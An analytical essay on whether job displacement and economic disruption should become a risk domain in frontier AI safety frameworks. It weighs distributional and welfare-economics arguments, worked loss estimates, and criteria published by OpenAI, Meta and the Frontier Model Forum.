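# Objections to treating economic disruption as an AI safety assessment domain

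## What would it mean to test AI models for economic disruption?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for a short list of severe dangers, usually help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. The companies have promised to add protections or hold a model back if it proves too capable in one of these areas. Some researchers and legislators want the list to include damage to the economy, above all to jobs. The dispute is only partly about how bad that damage will be, since a person can expect heavy job losses and still think that a pre-release safety test is the wrong way to deal with them.

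Labor displacement here means the loss of jobs, hours or wages because AI does work that people used to do for pay. Economic disruption is broader and includes both displacement and its effects on incomes, tax revenue and economic stability.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing its most capable models and acting on the results. Each danger the rules cover is called a risk domain. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Most cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, a few add manipulation or discrimination, and none has a domain for jobs or the economy. Meta's newer *Advanced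 AI Scaling Framework* covers only chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. The choice of domains now matters in law as well, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks.

### How a framework works

The procedure has four steps, which are clearest in the case of biological weapons. The example here is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), but the basic design is common to the field. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from the levels of capability at which a model could pose severe risks.

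The developer begins by describing how the harm could happen. For example, lack of expertise is one of the things that stops people with a basic technical education from making a known biological agent, and a model that explained the science and helped with laboratory problems might remove that obstacle. The harm also has to be very large. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Other frameworks and laws set different thresholds for catastrophic risk.

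Evaluators then test for the capability by asking the model long technical questions and comparing its answers with those of experts. They may also run an uplift trial, which measures how much better novices do with the model than without it.

The developer then compares the result with a capability threshold. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help beyond what was possible with the tools of 2021. This comparison is a way to isolate marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what existing tools and rival models already make possible. A model reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process itself once connected to equipment.

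The last step is the response. OpenAI commits not to release a "High" model until it has adequate safeguards, meaning measures OpenAI itself controls: refusals, monitoring of use, restricted access, and security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

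Companies act on these rules, sometimes before they are sure of the result. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI paused work on its Astra model, which it suspected of reaching the "Critical" level for cyberattack, and it confirmed the suspicion in September in *Path to Astra*. Putting a domain on the list can therefore interrupt a company's work on its best product for weeks.

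The four steps suit a model hazard, a danger traceable to what a particular model can do or tends to do. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and testing. Developers also restrict which domains they add. OpenAI has published five criteria for choosing them, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has its own.

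### The same steps applied to jobs

No one has published an example of an economic disruption domain, so this section can only sketch one. It would start with a displacement scenario. In one such scenario, a model can handle customer service calls from start to finish at a tenth of the cost of a person, and most large employers switch to it within two years. Several hundred thousand people lose their jobs faster than other employers can hire them, so they spend less and the government collects less income tax.

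Evaluators would give the model real assignments from an occupation, and experienced workers would grade the results against human work without knowing which was which. Benchmarks built on real work tasks already exist. Bengio and colleagues think these benchmarks can give some indication of which tasks and occupations AI will affect, but warn that they may not reliably predict what happens to employment or wages after a model is released.

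A threshold would need a number, and the choice of what to count matters a lot. It could be the share of an occupation's tasks that the model completes for less than the going wage, or the share of all workers whose tasks the model could affect, which economists call exposure. An exposure threshold of, say, one worker in ten would have been crossed years before any general loss of jobs appeared in the statistics. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that language models could affect at least half of the tasks of about 19% of US workers. Two later national studies, one Danish and one American, found no discernible link between AI and overall employment, though other research did find declines among young workers in the most exposed jobs.

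A test would also need a required response. The mildest would be for the developer to publish its results and warn the labor ministry. A stricter one would stage the release so that workers and employers had time to adjust, and the strictest would hold the model back, as "Critical" does in biology. Bengio and colleagues list slower deployment and building AI that complements workers among the measures researchers have proposed for labor market risks. They add that it is often hard to predict whether a given system will displace people, assist them or create new work.

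### Who has asked for something like it

Few people have specifically asked for AI models to be tested for economic disruption. In the US Senate, a bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would include labor markets in the scope of a federal AI evaluation program. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) lists "serious economic disruption" alongside loss of control and misuse as a risk of AI, but naming a risk is a smaller step than testing models for it. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei 2026) mentions data collection as the labor measure among the things safety advocates have sought.

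*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) makes the fullest argument from within AI research. It is a position paper, so it argues for a view instead of reporting new results, and it won an Outstanding Position Paper award at ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference. It criticizes safety research for concentrating on harmful content, manipulation and existential threats, and suggests that the greatest immediate risk may be the "systematic disruption of human agency and ...".

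They describe six risks. Competition pushes developers to rush models out and leave society with the costs, which they call technical debt. Automation advances faster than people can adapt, and favors the highly skilled. The gains go to the owners of a few firms. Poorer countries become dependent on AI from abroad. Students and scientists lose the habit of working things out for themselves. AI companies train on the work of writers and artists without paying for it.

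The first of these draws on the standard economic theory that people smooth their spending over a lifetime by borrowing when income is low, saving when it is high and living on the savings in retirement. To do this, they need some idea of what they will earn. Hazra and colleagues argue that if AI makes careers unpredictable, exposed workers will save more as a precaution and base their spending on their current pay. The harm would then extend to people who still have their jobs.

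Their main figures come from a study of online freelance work by Demirci and colleagues. Weekly posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% after ChatGPT came out, relative to jobs that need more manual work, and posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators came out. This is decent evidence that clients on such platforms bought less of the work AI could do. It doesn't show what happens to employment as a whole, because most employers can't cut back on labor as quickly as freelance clients can.

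The paper's recommendations differ from the four steps. Hazra and colleagues want governments to modernize unemployment insurance, strengthen safety nets and pay for retraining. They also want more competition and openness in AI development, better detection of AI-written text, compulsory watermarks, disclosure of training data with royalties for creators, and a stronger voice for workers in AI policy. Most of this is public policy, and none of it is a test that a model must pass before release. Two remarks come close to proposing such a test, but neither includes a capability to measure or a threshold. One is that AI researchers should "address safeguards" when they develop automated systems, and the other is that AI makers should use better safety benchmarks to measure how well their protections against AI-generated content work. Hazra and colleagues see the logic of slowing technological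 progress but prefer other measures, partly because development might continue elsewhere.

Hazra and colleagues also set out three opposing views. One is that markets will adapt, as they did after the Industrial Revolution, when new industries replaced the work of displaced artisans. Another is that technical work on keeping humans in control will achieve more than labor market policy, which could be premature or soon out of date. They don't directly rebut either view, although their point about the speed of automation partly answers the first.

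Hazra and colleagues do answer the third view, that AI safety should deal only with catastrophes, using a distinction from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. A decisive risk is a single catastrophic event, such as a takeover by a rogue AI. An accumulative risk builds up as many smaller harms weaken economic and social structures, until the damage is catastrophic. Hazra and colleagues count falling shared prosperity and impaired learning as accumulative risks. They add that human forecasts of distant catastrophes are too unreliable to be the sole basis for safety work. If they are right, safety researchers have a reason to study AI's effects on work, but a test of one model on one date might not detect a process that many models contribute to over many years.

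### Where the International AI Safety Report puts labor markets

The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing to an official survey of the field. More than 100 experts contribute to it, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies. It makes no policy recommendations. Both editions sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and place labor market risks in the systemic group.

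The wording has changed, though. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) introduced systemic risks as lying "beyond the risks directly posed by capabilities of individual models", a phrase that helps opponents of an economic disruption domain. Bengio and colleagues (2026) define systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment of highly capable AI "across society and the economy". This definition still attributes the risks to large-scale deployment but no longer contrasts them with risks from individual models.

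Another change supports treating economic disruption as a safety domain. The 2025 edition listed six systemic risks, including privacy, copyright and environmental harm. The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Of the six, only labor market risks remain in the systemic category, alongside a new entry on risks to human autonomy. The 2026 edition therefore treats labor market effects as a frontier risk. It also notes that layered safeguards, the main defense against misuse and malfunction, may be less effective against systemic risks.

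European law uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the term for both that European category and catastrophic risk under California law. Job losses that count as systemic in the *International AI Safety Report* do not necessarily count as systemic under European law or in OpenAI's framework.

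### The objections

Opponents of treating economic disruption as an AI safety assessment domain have four main objections. First, they argue that displacement is a question of who gains and loses from a useful technology, which governments should settle through taxes, benefits and labor law. Second, they argue that the ability that displaces workers is the same one customers pay for, so a developer could not suppress it without spoiling the product. Third, they expect a new domain to draw staff, time and attention away from tests for catastrophes. Fourth, they fear political capture, in which an interest group, a company or a governing party takes control of the testing and uses it for its own ends.

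## Is job displacement a harm done by a model or a question of who gains and who loses?

Written out in full, the argument from distribution has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI displaces workers by doing their tasks more cheaply, so total output rises while those workers lose income.
2. Because output rises, the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead.
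3. Taxes, transfers and labor law determine whether the losers receive that compensation.
4. Displacement is therefore a problem for legislatures and not for the people who test models.

The claim concerns what kind of problem displacement is and who has the means to fix it.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) provides the best recent support for the first two premises. It models an economy in which some workers can be replaced by AI, such as customer service agents and translators, some build AI, and the rest, such as nurses and many managers, neither build it nor can be replaced by it. As AI becomes more productive, the wages of replaceable workers fall in absolute terms because they compete with an ever cheaper machine. The builders' wages rise faster than output, and the third group's rise in line with it. Since output grows, a tax on the builders can fund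 a subsidy that leaves every group better off than before AI. The tax rate needed to maintain replaceable workers' old standard of living rises at first, then falls because the builders have become so much richer.

This depends on the convenient assumptions that workers who lose their tasks to AI always find other work, though at a lower wage, and that people work just as much when their taxes rise.

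As for the third premise, even people who want AI policy to take job losses more seriously tend to propose remedies that only a government can supply. Frazier (2024), in *AI Will Displace American Workers*, objects that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology left jobs out of its list of 12 risks from generative AI. Frazier asks Congress for better government data on displacement, emergency payments to laid-off workers and perhaps a national service program. Most of what Hazra and colleagues recommend is also public policy.

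### Why economists separate lost wages from pollution

Suppose smoke from a factory dirties the sheets at the laundry next door. The laundry's costs rise, nobody gains from the dirt, and the factory ignores the damage because it doesn't pay for it. Suppose instead that a second laundry with better machines opens across the street and forces the first to charge a dollar less per load. The first laundry's owner loses a dollar on each load, but the customer gains it. Economists call the smoke a technological externality and the lost dollar a pecuniary externality, an effect that reaches other people only through prices.

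Wages are prices, so when AI pushes down translators' pay, the people who hire them save what the translators lose. *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) sets out, and then criticizes, the traditional account, in which such gains and losses "net" out and do not make the economy less efficient. Pollution does make it less efficient, which is why governments tax or restrict it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies this distinction to jobs: "labor substitution is not itself an externality", although large-scale displacement may push costs onto workers and public budgets.

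Some people still lose, so economists need a way to call the change an improvement without weighing one person's happiness against another's. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, likened that weighing to taking a temperature with many thermometers that all work on different principles. He credited Nicholas Kaldor with a way around it. Kaldor was responding to a dispute about Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which ended protection for domestic grain at the landlords' expense. As the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* explains, Kaldor counted a change as an improvement if the people who gained could more than compensate the people who lost, whether or not they actually did. Economists now call this the Kaldor-Hicks test, and the second premise applies it to AI.

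### From a capability to a layoff

There is also a practical reason to doubt that a model itself displaces workers. Even if a model can handle customer service calls, several people have to make decisions before anyone loses a job, and each of them could decide differently.

Someone first has to turn the model into a product. One company might sell a system that answers calls by itself, while another uses the same model to suggest answers to a human agent. An employer then has to buy the product, connect it to the company's records and decide what to do with the time it saves. The employer could dismiss staff, leave vacancies unfilled or keep everyone and answer calls faster. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives two examples of employers who chose to cut. Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer support workers with AI agents, and in February 2026 the payments company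 Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Block's head, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same view within a year. His prediction implies that most had not yet done so, although they could buy much the same models.

Labor laws on notice, severance pay and consultation make dismissals slower and more expensive in some countries than in others. The same product could therefore lead to immediate layoffs in one country and to a gradual decline in staff through retirements in another.

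The effect on total employment then depends on customer demand and on whether new kinds of work appear. In a passage Frazier quotes, Sam Manning of GovAI, a research organization, argues that businesses may cut staff if demand doesn't grow enough to offset the gain in productivity. They may not need to if cheaper service brings in enough new business. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that new work has historically offset automation, but they cite research finding that displacement has intensified over the past four decades and that new work has not always kept pace.

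All this makes it hard to trace a lost job to a model even after the event, and someone testing a model before release has far less evidence. More than 10,000 people in the video game industry lost their jobs in 2023, and generative AI was part of the reason. Frazier concedes that even the best investigative journalists could not establish whether AI was the main cause.

Still, a causal chain with many branches can have a predictable outcome. If a model does a whole job for a third of the wage, competition will push most employers toward using it, and no single manager's decision will matter much. The branching is therefore a good reason to distrust a forecast about one model, but a weaker reason to distrust a forecast about the customer service industry.

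### A worked example: 2 million displaced workers

How one counts the losses matters a great deal. Suppose AI displaces 2 million American workers who earn $60,000 a year, and each loses the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings. Each worker loses $84,000, for a total of $168 billion.

The scenario is invented, but the 1.4 comes from *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011), which used US Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. The study covered men aged 50 or younger who had been in their job for at least three years and lost it in a mass layoff at an employer with 50 or more staff. It compared their later earnings with those of similar men who kept their jobs, and added up the shortfall over 20 years, discounted at 5% a year. The average loss was 1.4 years of previous earnings for men laid off when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years when it was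 above 8%.

The doubling is between years of low and high unemployment. The gap is smaller when Davis and von Wachter sort the same data by recession and expansion, so the common summary, that losses double in recessions, is not quite right. The right-hand column below applies their multipliers to the 2 million workers.

| Conditions when the worker loses the job | Years of earnings lost | Total for 2 million workers |
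|---|---|---|
| Unemployment below 5% | 1.06 | $127 billion |
| Unemployment below 6% | 1.4 | $168 billion |
| Economic expansion | 1.59 | $191 billion |
| Recession | 2.50 | $300 billion |
| Unemployment above 8% | 2.8 | $336 billion |

Most of what displaced workers lose comes from lower wages or shorter hours in later jobs, since most of them find other work. Ten to twenty years later, men who lost their jobs in a recession were still earning 15 to 20% less than they otherwise would have.

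These multipliers probably overstate the loss for an average laid-off worker. Davis and von Wachter chose to study the kind of job loss that does serious damage, and they note that many layoffs, perhaps most, cause little financial hardship. But the multipliers cover only earnings, not health. Among established workers who lost stable jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s, which Davis and von Wachter call a very bad case, death rates at first rose by as much as 100%. AI could also make losses worse than the historical average. Displaced workers did better if they quickly found a stable job in their old industry, and they couldn't do that if AI took over the same work at every employer.

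Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume, for illustration, that AI costs 30% of the wage it replaces. At that price, employers would save $42,000 a year on each job, or $84 billion a year in all. The savings would match the workers' $168 billion loss in a little over two years, or a little over four if unemployment was above 8%. If the savings lasted 20 years, they would be worth about $1.1 trillion at the same 5% discount rate, leaving a net gain of roughly $930 billion. Some of that gain would go to customers through lower prices.

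The result changes if AI is only slightly cheaper than people. If AI costs 90% of the wage, employers save $12 billion a year, and 20 years of that is worth about $157 billion. The workers lose more than the employers gain, so the change fails the Kaldor-Hicks test. For the gains to match the losses over 20 years, AI has to save about 11% of the wage, or 21% with the high-unemployment multiplier. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call technology that displaces workers without raising productivity much "so-so" automation. Such automation is an exception to the premise that the gains are big enough to pay for the losses.

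So the same event can be a loss of $168 billion or a gain of $930 billion, depending on whether one counts gross or net. If unemployment is high, the gross loss is well into the "hundreds of billions" that OpenAI uses to define severe harm. Safety testers would not use a net count for a cyberattack. If hackers emptied a bank, nobody would subtract the hackers' takings from the damage, even though theft is also a transfer. The usual justification for treating the two cases differently is that the bank has a right to its money, whereas workers have no right to protection from cheaper competition. That may be correct, but it is a judgment about rights that can't be derived from the totals.

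### Compensation that never arrives

Kaldor's test requires only that the gainers *could* compensate the losers, so a change can pass it even if displaced workers receive nothing. Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, thinks the test is best treated as one of economic efficiency. According to Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999), the economist Vilfredo Pareto took a stricter line in 1894, holding that compensation should count in economic policy only if it is actually paid. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, make the same complaint about AI, arguing that economists set themselves too easy a goal if they say that technology can make everybody better off but don't say how.

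The evidence supports the complaint. Davis and von Wachter report that even Germany's generous, long-lasting unemployment benefits replace only a modest share of what displaced workers lose. Frazier points out that unemployment insurance in the United States excludes many people who work through apps and pays little to those who qualify, and that retraining programs have had uneven results. Frazier cites Galesburg, Illinois, as an example of what can follow. The town lost a Maytag appliance factory in the early 2000s, and its median household income fell by 27% between 1999 and 2013.

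Redistribution can also reduce output. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a case in which transfers from innovators to workers reduce it so much that the workers end up worse off than before the innovation, so it would be rational for them to oppose the technology. Korinek and Stiglitz think there are probably ways to redistribute that lose less output, because governments can change patent law and other institutions as well as taxes. But they warn that innovators who have grown rich may use their influence to resist redistribution.

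This is a strong reply to anyone who uses the compensation test to dismiss the problem. It gives less support to testing models, since a tester can't compensate workers either. At most, it shows that other ways of limiting the damage become more valuable when governments fail to compensate workers. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) reach a version of this conclusion formally in *Steering Technological Progress*. In their model, the worse the safety net works, the more society gains by guiding innovation toward technology that raises demand for labor. Past a certain point, as labor loses value, the benefit of steering declines and the best policy shifts toward redistribution.

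### Losses that don't cancel out

A more fundamental reply is that losses through wages often don't cancel out. Greenwald and Stiglitz asked whether a government could introduce a small tax, compensate every household so that nobody is worse off, and still have money left. If it could, the original economy was inefficient. With complete markets, full information and no other distortions, the government would have nothing left. But if people can't insure against every risk, or if sellers know things that buyers don't, it almost always would have some. Greenwald and Stiglitz remark that these conditions describe, for practical purposes, all economies. Effects that seem to work only through prices can then reduce efficiency much as pollution does.

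Korinek and Stiglitz apply the result to AI by asking what insurance people would have bought before they knew whether they would be workers or innovators. Workers would have insured themselves against falling wages, and the winners from AI would now be paying out. Nobody sells such a policy because it is hard to write a contract about something not yet invented, and because innovators, who are best placed to sell the insurance, know more about the risk than the buyers do. If this argument is right, compensation would do what a complete insurance market would have done, and failing to pay it is inefficient as well as unfair.

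Korinek and Stiglitz also offer a historical case, which they suggest as one interpretation of the Great Depression. Farming became much more productive in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and crop prices and farm incomes collapsed. Many farmers couldn't borrow the money to move to the cities, and they could no longer afford what the cities made, so urban workers suffered too. There are other interpretations, but this one illustrates how a better technology can leave nearly everyone worse off for a time.

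*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) models workers who lose their occupation to automation. They will earn more once they have moved to a new one, but they can't borrow against that future income. They need money now, and the gains from automation mostly come later. Firms ignore this and automate too quickly. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that slowing automation would improve welfare by the equivalent of about 4% of consumption, even for a government that doesn't care about equality, and that giving each displaced worker $10,000 would achieve less.

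Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas look at spending instead. Displaced workers buy less, and most of the lost sales fall on firms other than the one that replaced them. The paper's illustrative values include a wage of $60,000 and ten competing firms. A firm that replaces a worker saves $42,000. The worker recovers 30% of the lost income from other sources and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so the ten firms together lose $21,000 in sales. The firm that replaced the worker bears a tenth of that, or $2,100. It will therefore automate any job where fitting AI into the work costs less than $39,900, whereas the ten firms acting together would stop at $21,000. Every firm can foresee this and still has no reason to hold back. In this model over-automation hurts the owners as well as the workers, so it can't be a transfer from one to the other.

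The baseline version assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products, which exaggerates the lost demand, but the effect remains when Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax that assumption. Nobody has yet shown that the effect is large in practice. Still, these papers together make it hard to argue that displacement is only about distribution.

They do much less to weaken the claim that displacement is a problem for legislatures. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation would remove the distortion, and that a universal basic income would leave the incentive to automate unchanged. Beraja and Zorzi want a temporary tax that slows automation while workers change occupations. Both taxes act on the employer's decision, and neither requires testing what a particular model can do. The finding about speed comes closest to supporting a role for developers, because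 a staged release would also slow automation, at least if rival developers didn't offer the same capabilities in the meantime.

### The part that developers play

Developers have some influence over whether AI replaces workers or assists them, because they decide what to build. Acemoglu and Restrepo have argued that the technology industry may be biased toward so-so automation, which displaces workers but raises productivity only slightly. Korinek and Stiglitz add that, in economic theory, the most profitable innovations are not necessarily the best ones for society, though they doubt that this applies to most innovation in AI. If developers could favor products that assist workers without making their products less useful, they would be partly responsible for some displacement, but whether they could do so is a separate question.

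The fact that employers decide on layoffs does not rule out treating job displacement as a harm done by a model. A model that explains how to make a pathogen also hurts nobody until a person decides to make and release it, yet most safety frameworks cover biological weapons. Developers take responsibility there because they can foresee that decision and make it harder to carry out. An employer's decision to buy a cheaper substitute for labor is at least as easy to foresee.

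A more convincing distinction is whether the developer is upholding an existing rule or making a new one. Releasing a pathogen is a crime, so a developer that refuses to help is upholding existing law. Replacing staff with cheaper technology is legal almost everywhere, and governments usually encourage it because it raises productivity. A developer that withheld a model to protect jobs would be making a rule that no legislature had passed. It would also be choosing between groups with legitimate interests, such as translators who want to keep their incomes and everyone who would benefit from cheap translation.

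The argument therefore fails as a claim that displacement is a mere transfer, but it holds as a claim about who has the authority to decide how much disruption to accept in exchange for cheaper goods, and who should bear the losses. Elected legislatures have a better claim to make that decision than a company's safety team does, and only they can tax and redistribute. This holds at least while displaced people have a labor market to return to, which they might not if nearly all paid work disappeared.

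Legislatures' responsibility for handling job displacement is a good reason not to let model testers veto a release because of jobs, but it doesn't mean testers have no role. Legislatures are also responsible for public health and laboratory safety, and few people would say this excuses developers from testing whether models can help with biological weapons. To conclude that testers have no role, opponents must also assume that a developer could do nothing useful with the results of a displacement test.

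## Does job displacement meet the published tests for a risk domain?

Developers and governments have published tests for deciding which dangers belong in a frontier safety framework. If job displacement fails those tests, opponents can argue that the rules exclude it and that anyone who wants it included has to explain why it deserves an exception.

The most explicit tests are the five criteria in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI sets thresholds and mandatory safeguards for a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five. California's law and the EU's Code of Practice set their own conditions.

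| Condition | What it requires | Does displacement meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm | Yes |
| Measurable | Capability tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Not yet |
| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Yes, if gross losses count |
| Net new | An outcome nobody could bring about at that scale or cost without frontier AI | Yes for AI as a whole, doubtful for most single models |
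| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can repair | Mostly no |
| Single incident (California) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property losses, from one incident | No |
| Specific to the most advanced models (EU) | A risk that depends on capabilities at the frontier | Arguable |

OpenAI published version 2 of its framework in April 2025 and announced a rewrite in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite is a response to models that are approaching or reaching the "Critical" thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes to monitoring, alignment and security, not to the choice of domains. OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, 2026, and its *Safety* news page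 shows no new version among the announcements from October 7 to November 9.

### Plausible and severe

Job displacement meets OpenAI's plausibility test, which requires only that it be possible to identify a causal pathway. One such pathway is employers replacing customer service staff with a model that handles calls at a tenth of the cost. The outcome is hard to forecast because it depends on many employers' decisions, but OpenAI doesn't require a forecast.

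The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, lists four features that make a risk suitable for a framework: heightened marginal risk, severity and scale, credibility, and velocity and irreversibility. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely, although developers have to avoid becoming too speculative. Displacement also passes the credibility test.

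Meta also requires at least one threat scenario that its evaluators can simulate. They could have a model answer a month's worth of customer calls, but they couldn't simulate how thousands of employers would then change their staffing. However, Meta includes biological attacks, which also depend on human decisions that no evaluator can simulate.

Whether job displacement is severe enough depends on the size of the event and on whose threshold is used. In the hypothetical case, 2 million displaced workers lose a gross total of $168 billion, which is about where OpenAI's range begins. The Forum's threshold is much lower, at tens of billions of dollars, and the Forum notes that the UK's National Risk Register also calls an event catastrophic if it causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. At the example's loss of $84,000 per worker, it takes about 240,000 displaced workers to reach $20 billion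 and about 2.4 million to reach $200 billion. A wave of layoffs confined to customer service could therefore meet the Forum's threshold but not OpenAI's.

OpenAI's definition also doesn't specify whether "economic damage" includes lost wages, or whether to subtract gains to employers and customers. If it means net damage, most displacement fails the test. But the test is easier to meet in another respect, because OpenAI asks whether a threat model within the capability area would create severe harm, not whether a single AI model would do so alone. An assessor may therefore add up the losses that several developers' models cause together.

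### Measurable

OpenAI counts a risk as measurable if evaluators can test for capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Evaluators can test whether a model does a task well, but job losses also depend on what happens afterwards. In software development, for example, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports Demirer, Musolff and Yang's finding that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

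Writing code is only part of producing software. Somebody also has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix whatever breaks. Suppose writing code takes up 36% of the work in a typical release. If AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180%) and everything else takes as long as before, the number of releases rises by 30%. The 36% is chosen to fit, and the real explanation may be more complicated, but the example shows that a large gain on one task can produce a modest gain in finished work.

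Converting these figures into job losses gives very different answers. If each programmer produced 180% more, a company could maintain its output with 64% fewer programmers. If each produced 30% more, it could manage with 23% fewer, but if customers also wanted 30% more software, it wouldn't have to dismiss anybody. Benchmark scores from before a model's release are even less directly related to employment, because they don't measure real work as coding activity does.

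Displacement can be measured in the way OpenAI requires, because a test has to track the *potential* for harm, not the amount that eventually occurs. Biology tests indicate whether a novice could do something that used to take an expert, and nobody expects them to predict the number of attacks. A displacement test could similarly indicate whether a model can do a whole job, what that would cost, and how often a person would have to correct it.

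OpenAI already has a threshold of roughly this kind. A model reaches "High" in AI self-improvement when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. One way to reach "Critical" is to produce a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. Both thresholds describe what AI adds to the output of a workforce. OpenAI can estimate this because it employs the researchers and can see what they produce, but it can see much less of what happens at the companies that buy its models.

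Exposure, the most readily available measure of displacement, reaches warning levels years before any general loss of jobs, so it doesn't closely track the potential for such a loss. A test of whole jobs might do better than a test of tasks, and researchers could check it by looking at what happened to employment in occupations where earlier models had scored well. Until a test has passed such a check, displacement does not meet the criterion.

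### Net new

Rapid job displacement by low-cost AI meets OpenAI's "net new" criterion, even though workers lost their jobs to machines, foreign competition and recessions long before frontier AI existed. The criterion is more permissive than its name suggests, because it covers any outcome that nobody could achieve "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" without frontier AI. OpenAI suggests the tools of 2021 as a baseline. An employer in 2021 could move a call center abroad or install a recorded menu, but could not buy software that handled most calls from start to finish for a tenth of the wage.

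Developers read the condition just as generously when the subject is crime. One outcome in Meta's framework is a cyberattack that causes large financial losses and takes significantly less money or time than it would without frontier AI. Ransomware already exists, so Meta is treating a steep fall in its cost as enough to meet the condition. It would be odd not to treat a steep fall in the cost of labor the same way.

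The condition is harder for a single model to satisfy. The Frontier Model Forum looks for a model that creates heightened risk and is not "merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". It describes two baselines that developers use: a fixed point in the past, such as OpenAI's 2021 baseline, and the world on the day of release, including rival products already on sale. Almost any capable new model adds a great deal to the risk of displacement compared with 2021. But if it does the same work as its rivals slightly better at the same price, it adds very little under the second baseline, because an employer who wanted to replace staff could already have done so.

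The Forum warns that the moving baseline can lead to "risk creep", where the total risk rises gradually. Displacement is an obvious candidate, since ten successive models could each add a negligible amount compared with the one before and together transform an occupation. Cyberattack has the same problem whenever several developers have similar models, so this is a weakness of marginal risk as a measure rather than a reason to exclude jobs in particular.

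### Instantaneous or irremediable

Job displacement does worst on OpenAI's last criterion. The criterion requires either that people feel the severe harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or that the harm is inevitable because there is no feasible way to remedy it.

A layoff hurts the person who loses the job immediately, but the severe harm at issue is the total across a very large number of people, which builds up over months or years as one employer after another decides to cut jobs. Much of it is lower pay in later jobs, spread over many years. The Forum says speed matters because its extreme risks typically come without adequate warning, so developers may have no time to react. Mass displacement, by contrast, would show up in vacancies, payrolls and benefit claims before most of it had happened. Even with a delay of a few months, those statistics would still provide a warning.

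Governments can also repair much of the damage, at least where the damage is lost income. They rarely pay enough, as supporters of an economic domain will point out, but a benefit that a legislature could enact next year is feasible even if the legislature chooses not to enact it. By contrast, no law could recall an engineered virus after its release.

Meta has the same criterion, and its description of the harms it excludes nearly fits job displacement. Its framework includes only risks that are plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms "may unfold gradually or be partially remediable" and calls them serious, but leaves them to other company processes.

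Yet the companies don't insist on immediate harm when they are worried enough about a risk. One of the cybersecurity outcomes on Meta's list is large-scale financial loss from automated scams, including "pig butchering", in which a swindler spends weeks or months winning a victim's trust before taking the money. Such losses accumulate gradually, victim by victim. On loss of control, Meta assumes that a catastrophe would eventually follow if people could no longer monitor their AI systems, without trying to list the harms that might result. OpenAI similarly justifies its self-improvement category as a "potentially irremediable" risk whose severe consequences are hard to predict.

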